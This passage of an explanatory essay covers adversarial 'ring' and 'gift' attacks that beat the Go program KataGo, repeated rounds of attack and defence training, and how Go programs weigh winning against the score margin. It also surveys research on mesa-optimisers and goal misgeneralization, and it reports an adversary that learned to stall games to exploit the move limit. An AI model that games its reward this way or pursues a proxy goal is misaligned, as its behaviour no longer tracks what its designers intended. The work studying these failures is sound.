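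Training games stopped after 900 moves, and the program then scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to drag out many of its games with long ko fights until they hit this limit, and the researchers worried that it would stall in positions where it was ahead only if the game was scored early. They began to score games that hit the limit as losses, worth −1, which cut the share of such games from 59 to 22 per cent. Because KataGo's scoring also gives some weight to points, a crushing defeat could be worth as little as −1.35, so stalling was still better than losing badly. The stalling stopped completely only when the researchers lowered the value of these games to −1.6.

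### A larger ring

In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to its training. By May the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91 per cent to zero in 200 games, and the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent. The ring attack also lost effectiveness faster than the original attack had after the first repair.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May network. It builds a bigger, oblong ring, and it won 75 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. Here is the whole contest over rings, with training measured in days on one V100 processor:

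| KataGo network | Ring positions in its training | Days to train the new adversary | Its win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None added | 2,223 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Based on the original attack | 1,155 | 47% |
| December 2023 | More kinds, found by players | 1,098 | 65% |
| May 2024 | The December attack as well | 293 | 75% |

The first adversary started from random weights, and each of the others started from an earlier ring adversary, so the figures for the later ones leave out the earlier training. Including that training, the last adversary took 3,671 days of compute, about 9 per cent of the compute used to train its victim.

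Defenders of the repairs can point out that no later adversary has matched the original 97 per cent win rate, and that the attackers have needed more computation in total. Wang and colleagues found that each percentage point of win rate took more computation against the repaired network, and thought it plausible that far more training of this kind would make an attack impractical. The December adversary always built nearly the same shape inside its ring, which may mean that few shapes still worked.

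The May 2024 result is evidence against steady progress. An attacker who already had a ring adversary needed only 293 more days, less than 1 per cent of KataGo's own training, to beat a network that had just learned to resist the previous attack. The drop from 1,098 days gives no sign that the next attack was getting harder to find. It does not show that KataGo had become easier to beat either, because Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December run was slow for reasons specific to that run, including an overlong curriculum.

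### Nine rounds of attack and defence

To protect KataGo's ordinary play, its developers made ring positions only a tiny part of its training. Tseng and colleagues trained more heavily against the attack. They took the network that had lost to the original attack, trained it against the adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round of defence, 18 per cent of the games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. The method needed no hand-written positions, and the defender's training data included games from all its earlier rounds.

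With 256 visits, each new defender quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it was training on. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. However, its win rate rarely reached 100 per cent, and it kept losing when it used very little search. The last adversary had about a quarter as much training as the last defender, but it still won 59 per cent of their games when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42 per cent when it used 65,536.

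All nine adversaries attacked rings. The attacks differed in the ring's size and place, and most of all in the small group inside it. A human defender would barely notice these differences, but the AI defender's skill against one attack did not carry over smoothly to another.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary against the final defender alone, starting from the early version without a ring strategy. It rediscovered the ring by a different route, leaving many stones in atari along the way. With less than 5 per cent of the defender's training, it won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent, and further training did not help, whereas the original adversary had improved rapidly against long searches once it could beat short ones. This suggests that nine rounds gave the defender real protection against a new attacker when the defender also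 uses a long search, and that only the adversary trained through the whole series could still beat it at high visits.

Another adversary trained against the final defender won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits and then stalled in the same way. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's project website, describes a game in which the adversary first places a stone at move 9. The researchers aren't sure what the delay achieves. Changing one of KataGo's settings for passing defeats this adversary, but they expect that training against the changed setting would have produced a different adversary.

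The training that protected the defender also made it weaker in ordinary play. The final defender lost 66 per cent of its games against the network it had started from, with 4,096 visits each. The method also needed a lot of computation, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

### A network without convolution

The weakness may come from the kind of network. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, whose layers mostly combine the values at each point with those of nearby points. Wu's hypothesis about miscounted liberties depends on information passing step by step in this way.

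A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go entirely through self-play, so that it could not inherit mistakes from a convolutional program's games. It was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same amount of search. They estimated that it still reached the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project website, rates it just short of superhuman.

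The transformer network had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had never played it before, won 2.5 per cent of their games at 512 visits, far more than a player of the adversary's strength should. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11×11 boards, and a human expert could beat it with the same strategy.

The adversary had used more than four times as much computation as the transformer, although the extra training to adapt it took less than the transformer's own training. The experiment still shows that the fault can arise without convolution, because the transformer developed it on its own. Convolution may still make the fault worse. Tseng and colleagues cite parallel work in which a hybrid of the two designs resisted ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, without becoming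 immune. They also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

### KataGo in 2026

In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says the added examples have helped KataGo correctly evaluate the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he calls the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all such positions.

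Wu's explanation covers eyes as well as liberties. An eye is false if the stones around it aren't properly connected, so that the opponent can capture some of them and force the owner to fill the eye in. Players usually judge this from the four points diagonal to the eye, and if the opponent holds two of them, the eye is probably false. In a ring-shaped group, stones that look cut off at one eye may be connected around the ring through the other. Two eyes that both look false can therefore keep the whole group alive, a shape known as the two-headed dragon. People find this confusing at first, then grasp it from a few examples. Wu thinks a network applies the rule for ordinary groups to rings too, and needs to train on very many exceptions.

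He doubts that adding examples can ever fully remove the weakness. A fight around a ring can vary in the number of liberties on each side, which of them the groups share, the sizes of their eyes, the kos between them and the number of groups involved. These combine into far more cases than anyone could write down, so the network will still misjudge some large rings with the wrong mixture of features.

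In 2026 KataGo itself moved to transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, promises stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but gives no results for rings. Apparently no one has published how often a newly trained ring adversary beats any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. The earlier transformer experiment gives reason not to assume the new design is immune, though that program was much weaker and had no special training on rings.

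Shin Jin-seo's handicap match in July 2026 doesn't settle the matter either, since he won by ordinary play. In the first game he tried to surround KataGo's entire central group, but the attempt backfired, according to International Business Times. One failed encirclement by a player who may not have been aiming for a ring is very weak evidence that the trap no longer works.

### Why the repairs stay narrow

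Ordinary lack of skill is a poor explanation for these failures, because KataGo kept getting stronger between 2022 and 2024 and a new adversary could still beat it every time. Tseng and colleagues propose a test to distinguish lack of skill from a weakness that humans don't share. An observer who can see what is coming chooses a moment in the game and hands the decision to a person of ordinary skill, who gets no hint about the danger. If that person would reliably and deliberately do much better than the program, the program has such a weakness. Every defended network failed this test. An amateur facing a ring attack captures the weak group inside the ring while there is time, and one facing the gift attack connects the stones.

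Self-play, the obvious explanation once convolution is ruled out, accounts only for the absence of rings from the training games. In the nine-round experiment, nearly a fifth of the defender's new games were against an opponent that specialised in rings, and it still didn't learn the general idea that an amateur picks up in minutes. How these networks generalise must be part of the explanation, so Tseng and colleagues leave open whether the cause is AlphaZero's method or deep learning more broadly.

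A supporter of more training can reply that the nine adversaries all came from one lineage and exposed the defender to only a few kinds of ring. Learning to resist a known attack takes little compute, so training against a large and varied enough set of attacks might cover all the possible ones. That would require a much faster way of finding attacks, and if Wu is right about the number of combinations, some would always remain.

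The other route is to change who the program trains against. Some methods keep a population of different players and train each new one against a mixture of them. DeepMind's DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, instead adjusts the learning process so that it settles towards a Nash equilibrium. A program trained either way might discover the ring attack during training and learn to stop it. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying both methods in Go, where they remain untested against this attack. If such a program reached KataGo's strength and was still vulnerable to the attack, the weakness could no longer be attributed to self-play.

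## Does the agent pursue the win, or something close to it?

The ring attack shows what KataGo misjudges, but the final score is better evidence of what a Go program aims for when its judgement is sound. The win signal is the same whatever the margin, so a program that pursues only the win can be expected to waste points when they don't affect the result. Professionals noticed AlphaGo doing this during its 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

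### Giving points away

In the second game, AlphaGo's move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators thought it was an obvious mistake, but AlphaGo won. An Younggil, a professional player, suggested that people might read AlphaGo's slack moves as declarations of victory. One of AlphaGo's developers explained that the program maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin.

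An invented choice between two moves shows the difference:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 99% | 90% |
| Margin when it wins | 0.5 | 30 |
| Margin when it loses | −0.5 | −10 |
| Average win signal | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Average margin | 0.49 | 26 |

An agent that maximises its chance of winning picks A, the safer move, and one that maximises the margin picks B. People also play safe when they are ahead, so choosing A is not unique to machines. Moves that give up points without making the win any safer are stranger. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues attribute these moves to the programs' lack of any information about the score. If ten different moves all win more than 99 per cent of the time, their estimated values are nearly equal, and small errors in the estimates can decide which one the program plays.

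The margin is therefore a poor guide to how much stronger such a program is. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie by only half a point in the first game of their 2017 match, but that does not mean he came close to winning.

### After move 78

Lee's only win, in the fourth game, involved two different failures. AlphaGo was leading when Lee wedged a white stone into its central position at move 78. Aja Huang of DeepMind later explained that AlphaGo had not rated the move as likely and did not find the right continuation. This was a misjudgement, and Huang said in June 2016 that a corrected version of the program answered the move correctly and kept its lead.

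AlphaGo still put its chance of winning at about 70 per cent when it replied to Lee's wedge. The estimate collapsed around move 87, and over the next fifteen moves or so AlphaGo played several strange moves that made its position worse. A person who is behind usually tries to keep the deficit small and waits for a mistake, because an opponent is more likely to lose a lead of three points than one of thirty. A value estimate learned from games between strong copies of one program may not reflect this difference, since a strong copy would rarely lose either lead.

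The search can then favour pointless threats. Suppose a solid move wins 2 per cent of the time, and another move makes a crude threat with one obvious answer. The program wins 1 per cent of the time if the opponent gives that answer and 90 per cent of the time if the opponent ignores the threat. If the search makes 97 per cent of its visits to the obvious answer and the rest to replies that ignore the threat, the average is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 90, or about 3.7 per cent. The threat therefore scores higher than the solid move, although any competent opponent would answer it and playing it often loses points. This probably explains some of AlphaGo's moves in that game. When the program is well ahead, a gain of 1.7 percentage points from such a threat would seldom matter, because sound moves differ by more than that or win anyway.

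### Moving the komi

Programmers had tried the obvious remedy, rewarding the margin itself, long before AlphaGo. Their programs evaluated a position by playing it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves. Brian Sheppard, discussing Wu's paper on the Computer-go mailing list in 2019, recalled that programs that maximised wins outperformed those that maximised the margin, because an occasional huge win doesn't make up for many small losses. Morandin and colleagues expect the same problem in AlphaZero's search, which averages values over many positions, so a small chance of an enormous win could outweigh a near-certain win by half a point.

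But Sheppard, who had written a Go program himself, also said that a program counting only wins sometimes lets its lead shrink too far and loses a game it could have won.

One answer was dynamic komi, in which the program changes the komi it uses in its calculations when the share of winning playouts leaves a range such as 40 to 60 per cent. Suppose it leads by 12 points and wins 95 per cent of its playouts. If it adds an imaginary 10 points to the opponent's score, it might win only 60 per cent, and a move that wastes 2 points now lowers that figure noticeably. When it is far behind, it adds imaginary points to its own score instead. The search still counts only wins, but it uses the adjusted komi to decide which playouts are wins.

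### Bonus points in SAI

SAI, which Morandin and colleagues built from Leela Zero, has a network that estimates the chance of winning for every possible komi at once. For the player to move in position $s$, that chance with $x$ extra points is

$$\rho_s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_s(\alpha_s+k_s+x)}}$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is the player's expected lead on the board and $k_s$ is the komi, which is positive for White and negative for Black. The number $\beta_s$ measures how settled the score is, and a larger value makes the curve steeper. The network outputs $\alpha_s$ and $\beta_s$ instead of a single chance of winning.

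The formula also shows why points stop mattering when a program is far ahead. With $\beta_s = 1$ and a lead of 10 points after komi, the chance of winning is 99.995 per cent. A move that loses 2 points lowers it to 99.966 per cent, a difference far smaller than the network's usual errors. If the program evaluates the position as if it had 10 fewer points, the same move lowers its chance from 50 to 12 per cent.

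SAI's training uses only wins and losses. A single result isn't enough to determine the two numbers the network estimates for each position, so the researchers restarted some self-play games from the middle, with the komi reset to make the position even. The network therefore trained on lopsided boards where either side could still win.

During play, SAI's search can maximise a modified value. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, a follow-up that moved from a 7×7 board to a 9×9 one, define it as

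$$\nu(r)=\frac{1}{x_\lambda-x_\mu}\int_{x_\mu}^{x_\lambda}\rho_r(u)\,du,\qquad \rho_s(x_\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}+(1-\eta)\,\rho_s(0)$$

where $s$ is the current position, $r$ is a position that the search has reached, and $\eta$ stands for $\lambda$ or $\mu$. The right-hand equation finds how many imaginary points would move the current chance of winning some of the way towards 50 per cent. The left-hand one averages the chance of winning at $r$ over a range of such adjustments. If $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are both 0, the program plays only to win. If both are 1, it always chooses as though the current position were even, and so tries to gain every point. The program fixes the range at $s$, because recalculating it at each $r$ would forgive a blunder by handing out extra points afterwards.

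The researchers tested three strong networks with different settings. The table gives their average results as White, against copies of themselves and against the weakest network in the test, which was still stronger than a strong amateur. The average margins include only won games.

| Value that the search maximises | Wins against weakest | Margin | Wins against itself | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
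| Chance of winning ($\lambda=\mu=0$) | 97.2% | 7.5 | 69.2% | 8.9 |
| Average between the real game and an even one ($\lambda=1$, $\mu=0$) | 96.5% | 16.6 | 57.3% | 13.6 |
| Chance of winning from an even game ($\lambda=\mu=1$) | 80.8% | 31.2 | 43.8% | 15.5 |

Against the weak opponent, the middle setting more than doubled the margin while barely reducing the number of wins. Each extra point came with a much larger drop in wins when the opponent was equally strong. In those games, when the program played Black, which starts slightly behind under the komi of 7.5, the greediest setting cut its win rate from 30 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If a program evaluates a losing position as even, its evaluation doesn't favour the risks it needs to take to win.

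SAI's games against people show that a small winning margin can understate an agent's strength. Playing only to win, SAI beat Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength, by 2.5 points in an even game. It then won with handicaps of 2 and 4 points. It lost its first game with a 6-point handicap, but won the next by 1.5 points after the players swapped colours.

Changing the target sometimes helped SAI win when it was far behind. In one test, the three strong networks played White with a komi of 6.5 against the weakest network, which started with two extra stones on the board. Before the change, two of the three won less than 5 per cent of these games. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, which made them choose moves as though they were less far behind, those two won 12 and 22.5 per cent. The third network did no better than before, and results with smaller handicaps were inconsistent. Still, two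 networks won more often when they stopped maximising their estimated chance of winning, so maximising that estimate is evidently not the same as winning as often as possible.

### The price of a point in KataGo

KataGo's search also gives weight to the margin, but it does so by adding a separate term to the value of winning. For a final margin of $x$ points, Wu defines the total as

$$u(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)+c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

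The sign is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $b$ is the width of the board. The constant $c$ was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that. At the start of each search, the program sets $x_0$ to the network's predicted margin. The arctangent rises fastest near $x_0$ and then flattens, so it rewards securing a few likely points more than trying for a huge win. The program calculates the average of the second term from the network's predictions of the average score and its spread.

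On a full-size board with $c$ at 0.4, one extra point near the predicted score adds about 0.013 to a move's value, as much as a rise of two-thirds of a percentage point in the chance of winning. In the earlier choice, with $x_0$ at 0, move A is worth 0.99 and move B 1.02. With $x_0$ at 26, they are worth 0.74 and 0.82. KataGo's formula rates B higher both times because of its larger margin, even though B wins nine fewer games in a hundred.

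Sheppard likened KataGo's term to a tiebreaker in older programs, which he believed Pachi had introduced. The tiebreaker based 90 per cent of a playout's value on the result and 10 per cent on a curve that rose with the margin. With those weights, A would beat B however steep the curve was, so Wu's term is considerably more than a tiebreaker.

Because $x_0$ moves, the value of a point also changes during a game. If the network predicts an even score, improving a 30-point win to a 40-point win adds about 0.03. Once it predicts a 30-point win, the same improvement adds about 0.12. A larger margin is always better under the formula, but how much risk it is worth depends on the score the network predicted when the search began.

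When he released KataGo, Wu reported that the preference for points sped up learning, as far as he had tested, and let the program play reasonably in handicap games, which were difficult for other programs trained from scratch. *Updates and a New Run*, published by Jane Street, the trading firm where he developed KataGo, also credits this preference for the program's strong moves from far behind and its popularity for handicap games. The claim about handicap games fits how the formula works, but the claim about learning speed is harder to assess because the test runs in Wu's paper removed the network's predictions of ownership and score without separately removing the preference for points.

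### No desperate risks

After beating KataGo with a two-stone handicap in 2026, Shin Jin-seo told The Korea Times that AI's weakness seemed to be that it was too perfect and took no desperate risks even when behind. According to win-rate analysis, his chance of winning the third game never fell below 95 per cent, so an agent pursuing only the win would have had good reason to gamble.

Suppose a solid move wins by half a point 1 per cent of the time and otherwise loses by 10 points. A gamble wins by half a point 3 per cent of the time and otherwise loses by 60 points. The next table compares this choice with the earlier one, setting $x_0$ to 0 for the program that is ahead and to −10 for the one that is behind.

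| Quantity maximised | Ahead: A or B | Behind: solid move or gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average win signal | A (0.98 against 0.80) | Gamble (−0.94 against −0.98) |
| Average margin | B (26 against 0.49) | Solid move (−9.9 against −58.2) |
| KataGo's formula, $c=0.4$ | B (1.02 against 0.99) | Solid move (−0.98 against −1.23) |

KataGo's preference for points could therefore explain the behaviour Shin described. Sheppard made a similar point in 2019, when someone suggested that rewarding the score would make KataGo play more dangerously. He replied that such a reward makes a program avoid risk, because its purpose is to keep points the program already has.

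Another possible explanation is that KataGo's search treats the opponent as a copy of itself. A copy would refute most desperate tricks, so the program may rate them as hopeless even when a person might fall for them. Training may also have contributed. In Wu's original run, only one game in twenty gave Black extra moves at the start, and in nine-tenths of those the program adjusted the komi to compensate White, so KataGo had little practice at recovering from an uncompensated handicap.

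The remark is one player's impression of three games, and it doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. A direct test would be to run KataGo on the same positions with $c$ set to 0. If it then chose riskier moves, the preference for points would be at least partly responsible.

### What the programmers wrote and what the network learned

What the search maximised affected how all these programs treated points. This supports the claim that training objectives shape behaviour, because training determines what the value estimate means. A value head trained on wins predicts wins, so a search that maximises its output will tend to neglect the margin of victory. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, was first trained to imitate people, who usually try to keep their points, yet the finished program gave points away.

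The programmers wrote the search rule that prefers moves with a high value, so this preference doesn't show that the network itself has winning as its goal. If they put a minus sign in front of every value estimate, the same network would help the program look for ways to lose. The policy head would hinder that search by suggesting good moves, but the value head's predictions would be equally useful for winning or losing.

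KataGo separates winning from scoring points especially clearly. The value head predicts the winner, and Wu's formula combines that prediction with the predicted score. Nobody trained the value head to prefer points, and a programmer can change how much points count by editing the constant $c$ in the formula.

Morandin and colleagues came close to isolating the search rule in their 7×7 work. They gave 13 trained networks five positions with more than one winning move, one of which won by the largest margin, and tested each network with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5 and 1. In three of the positions, raising $\lambda$ made the programs choose the highest-scoring move more often. The networks stayed the same throughout, so the change cannot have come from anything they had learned.

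The other two positions suggest that a network itself can favour moves that gain points, even when the final search counts only the win. In one of them, White was 14.5 points ahead after komi and would have won with any legal move, even a pass. With $\lambda$ at 0, the programs still chose the highest-scoring move more than 90 per cent of the time. The policy head probably favoured it because similar moves had decided closer games in training. Some of the training runs had also used $\lambda$ at 0.5 in self-play, so those policy heads may have learned a preference for points from the search.

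The program directly pursues a high estimate of its chance of winning, even if "agent" means the whole program, including the search. That is a reasonable use of the word, and one could argue that the agent in this sense pursues winning, whoever wrote the rule. The estimate and the win usually go together, but they diverge in the ring attack and in SAI's handicap games, where two networks won more often with a distorted estimate.

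Whether the network itself has an aim depends partly on which theory of learned goals one accepts, but researchers could at least remove the search and have the policy head play alone from positions where it is far ahead. If it still gave up points for safety, the tendency would be stored in the network's weights. The policy head might still only be reproducing the search's choices, since it is trained to match them whether or not it represents winning.

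## Does the network hold an aim or a collection of habits?

When KataGo loses a ring of stones that a beginner could have saved, the failure can be described as a mistaken belief, a wrong goal or a habit that failed in that position. People who write about learned goals disagree about which of these descriptions can be true of a network. Some look for a search process inside the network, some expect training to build mostly habits, and some think a system has a goal if assuming that goal predicts what the system does.

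### An optimiser inside the network

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in because its designer searched for a design that would, but the cap itself does no searching, so it is not an optimiser.

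Training is an optimiser because it searches for network weights that give a low loss. The network it finds might also run a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and the objective of its search a mesa-objective. Training favours networks that perform well, whatever their mesa-objectives are. A network that pursues only a proxy for the training objective can therefore perform well throughout training, then perform badly later if pursuing the proxy no longer achieves the training objective.

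KataGo's whole program fits the definition, but its programmers wrote the search and chose what it maximises. The theory applies to the network only if the network contains a second search that nobody wrote and that runs while the network evaluates a single position.

### Reward as a force that shapes habits

Alexander Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent trained with reward does not necessarily want reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training. This leaves the agent with tendencies that used to bring reward, and it need not represent reward at all.

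This describes KataGo's network well in one respect, because training uses the win signal to adjust the network but never gives it that signal as an input.

Turner's essay applies less well to the program as a whole. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to methods in which reward directly strengthens or weakens the agent's own choices. In AlphaZero's method, the policy head learns to copy the search, and the search favours moves with a high predicted result. So the program plans towards something very close to its reward, even if the network alone has only learned habits from that planning.

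### The coin at the end of the level

Hubinger and colleagues had no clear example of a trained network with the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives one from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over the obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

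The training reward was correct here, unlike in the case of the robot arm that flipped its block. But "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level. Moving the coin in even a small share of those levels made the failure much rarer.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the phenomenon as what happens when a system's capabilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not. In one of their examples, an agent learns to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replace the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent keeps following, even though it loses reward.

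The condition about capabilities is essential because an agent must still act skilfully when it fails before a wrong goal becomes a better explanation than a lack of ability. If the CoinRun agent had fallen into the first pit, nobody would have said that it was pursuing the end of the level. A Go agent that overlooks the capture of its largest group doesn't obviously meet this condition.

### Goals as good predictions

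The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a less demanding standard, which he explained using chess computers. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he says one can predict such a machine from its physics, from its design, or by asking what a rational player with its information would do to win. He calls the last method the intentional stance. It is the only practical way to predict a good chess program, and in Dennett's view a system whose behaviour it reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires.

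He also tells of a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The complaint was accurate and useful for predicting the program's play, although no part of the program stored such a rule. On this view, failing to find a desire to win among KataGo's weights doesn't refute the claim that it wants to win.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number. It asks how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a utility function $U$ than by guessing at random. For a single decision, the measure comes to

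$$G_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\beta(a\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{n_s}\right],\qquad p_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_U(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_U(s,b)}}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of moves available in position $s$, and $Q_U(s,a)$ is the expected utility after move $a$. $\beta$ sets how reliably the imagined agent picks the better move, and the formula uses the value that best predicts the real system $\pi$. A score of zero means that the assumed goal does not help predict the system.

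### Two hypotheses about the lost ring

In the cyclic attack, KataGo leaves its ring undefended until the adversary can capture it. The network may be aiming to win but misjudging the ring's liberties. It may instead be following a proxy for safety that nearly always goes with winning in self-play, such as having large connected groups that look secure.

Ordinary games can't show whether the network holds an aim or a collection of habits. Suppose a program chooses among four moves in each of 100 positions, and only one of the four wins. In 97 familiar positions, the winning move also looks safest, and the program plays it. In the other three, which are ring positions, the program still plays the safest-looking move, and it loses.

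| Assumed goal | Score on the 97 familiar positions | Score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| Looking safe | 1.39 | 1.39 |

On the familiar positions, both goals predict every move and get the highest possible score, the logarithm of 4. Collecting any number of extra games of the same kind would not distinguish the two goals.

The ring positions favour the safety hypothesis, but for a poor reason. The formula uses the real consequences of each move, so a program that aims to win but misjudges liberties loses points in the same way as one with a different aim. A fair test of the hypothesis that the network aims to win would calculate $Q_U$ from the consequences the network predicts, which requires looking inside it or finding positions where it judges the stones correctly.

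The second option suggests a test:

| Situation | Aims to win, misjudges liberties | Follows a proxy for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar position | Plays soundly | Plays soundly |
| Ring in danger, which the network rates as safe | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Ring in danger, which the network sees | Rescues it | Rescues it |
| Correctly judged group that it must give up to win | Gives it up | Keeps it |

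Only the last row separates the hypotheses. Crude versions of the proxy already fail that test, because strong players sacrifice stones all the time and a program that tried to save every group would not beat professionals. The stronger KataGo networks had also stopped making the unnecessary defensive moves that sometimes saved an early network from the adversary. A network that strongly favoured safety could have kept making them at little risk in games it expected to win easily. A subtler proxy that permits every sacrifice common in self-play remains possible, and ordinary games cannot test for it.

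### What 99 per cent confidence shows

While the adversary closes in, KataGo's value head usually puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent. Wang and colleagues measured the error in these estimates throughout the game. In the games KataGo lost, the error stayed high until about 40 or 50 moves before the end, then fell close to its level in self-play. In some games the estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss.

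This is good evidence against one version of the second hypothesis, in which the network registers that it is losing and plays for safety anyway, because the output that should register a loss does not. Both heads read from the same shared layers, so the natural explanation is that something in those layers misrepresents the ring.

The value head's figure of 99 per cent is a prediction of winning, and it does not show that the network has winning as an aim. Training would have produced the same kind of value head whatever tendencies the policy head had. The value head may itself work by adding up signs of safety, a proxy for winning, in which case the figure is that proxy expressed as a probability.

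Giving KataGo longer searches looks like a more promising test, because search can show where a line of play leads. Wang and colleagues took six positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to save the game, with the capture three moves away. With 50,000 visits it found a correct move in two positions, and with 500,000 it found one in five. The sixth position needed between 1 million and 2.5 million visits. In five harder positions from games against a million-visit KataGo, even a billion visits did not help.

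Losing the ring means losing both the game and the safe group, so a search guided by either winning or keeping the group would avoid it. Saving the ring when its search finds the danger therefore doesn't show that KataGo plays to win.

### KataGo's activations on a broken ring

Wang and colleagues used several pairs of near-identical boards to show the sharp change in KataGo's activations at layer 26 when a ring is broken. They made each pair by moving one stone or changing the colour of one or two, without changing the best move or the safety of any group.

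One pair came from a board the team had constructed and another from a game between a team member and KataGo. In both, the ring was dead. The difference appeared in the same few channels each time, and in two of those channels it covered the whole board, not just the area around the ring.

Two more pairs of boards served as checks. In the first, the ring was alive anyway, and the same channels differed less. Wang and colleagues suggest that the illusion created by the ring matters less when the group is safe for other reasons. In the second, the ring had a gap in both boards, and moving a stone produced no unusual difference in those channels. So the channels respond to the ring itself rather than to any small change on the board.

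The mistake may begin earlier in the network, and layer 26 may only be where its consequences are easiest to see. Wang and colleagues compared nine successive versions of KataGo, the last two of which had trained on ring positions. Those two began to differ clearly from the others around layer 16, and differed more strongly around layers 21 and 22.

The researchers observed these channels without altering them, so it is still unclear what the channels do. They could hold a mistaken estimate of the group's safety, as the first hypothesis requires, or the safety proxy that the second describes. If resetting them to their values on the broken ring made KataGo rescue its stones, that would show that they cause the blunder. It would not show whether they work as a belief or as a goal.

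### Counting round and round

Wu conjectures that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once, which would explain the mistake. In a post in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he compares the method to walking along a group in every direction and counting until the group ends, which never happens in a ring.

Suppose a row of 12 stones has three liberties in total. At each step, every stone adds its own liberties to the count it has received from the left and passes the sum to the right, and does the same in the other direction. After 11 steps the counts have crossed the whole row, and each stone gets the correct total, 3, by adding its own liberties to the counts from left and right. If the stones form a ring instead, the counts go all the way round in 12 steps. Each direction then delivers 3, so the total is at least 6, and after 24 steps it is at least 12. KataGo's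 network had 40 blocks of layers, enough for the counts to go round several times.

The network handles the small loop of stones around an ordinary eye because a few layers can process the whole shape at once and it occurs in almost every game. It is less reliable with large rings that are in real danger. Wu estimates that the simple method works in more than 99.9 per cent of natural games, so training does little to replace it with a harder one.

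Wu also tested whether the surrounded stones or the liberties inside the ring cause the misjudgement. Neither seems to be the cause, because the misjudgement disappears when he edits the position so that the ring no longer joins up but the enemy stones inside remain surrounded. He suspects the fault is more likely to lie in how the network counts eyes than in how it counts liberties. In training, a group with two or more eyes is alive almost regardless of what surrounds it, so counting one eye twice should produce a confident mistake. Having many liberties is weaker evidence, since a group can have many and still die.

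Wu was more than 70 per cent confident in the general account. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also misjudged rings, which weakens the part of the account that depends on convolution but not the part about rare positions.

If Wu is right, the first hypothesis describes the failure better, because the network wrongly predicts which stones will live. But a count that usually tracks safety is also a proxy for safety. The hypotheses differ only in whether the network uses the count to estimate who will win or acts to increase the count itself. If a program stored its facts and goals separately, we could look up which role the count had. A network may have no such division, in which case the hypotheses could be two descriptions of the same computation.

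### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

Ladders, the zigzag chases across the board, are a better-understood case of a network assessing whether stones will live. Such a chase fails if one of the defender's stones lies in its path. Leela Zero's network receives no precomputed facts about ladders. Researchers made 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether a blocking stone was present. The network typically gave the move continuing the chase a probability of 39.7 per cent without the blocking stone and 3.4 per cent with it.

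They used activation patching to find where the network computes this judgement. They ran the network on the board without a blocking stone, but replaced some of its activations with those from the board that had one. If this lowered the probability the network gave to the chase, the replaced activations must carry information about the blocking stone. One channel out of 256, patched in the first five layers, accounted for about 80 per cent of the change, and the next best channel for 16 per cent.

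Information can travel only two points per layer in this network, so at the distances tested the blocking stone couldn't affect the chasing move before about the fourth layer. The network's judgement of simple ladders is nearly complete by then, which is about as early as its design allows.

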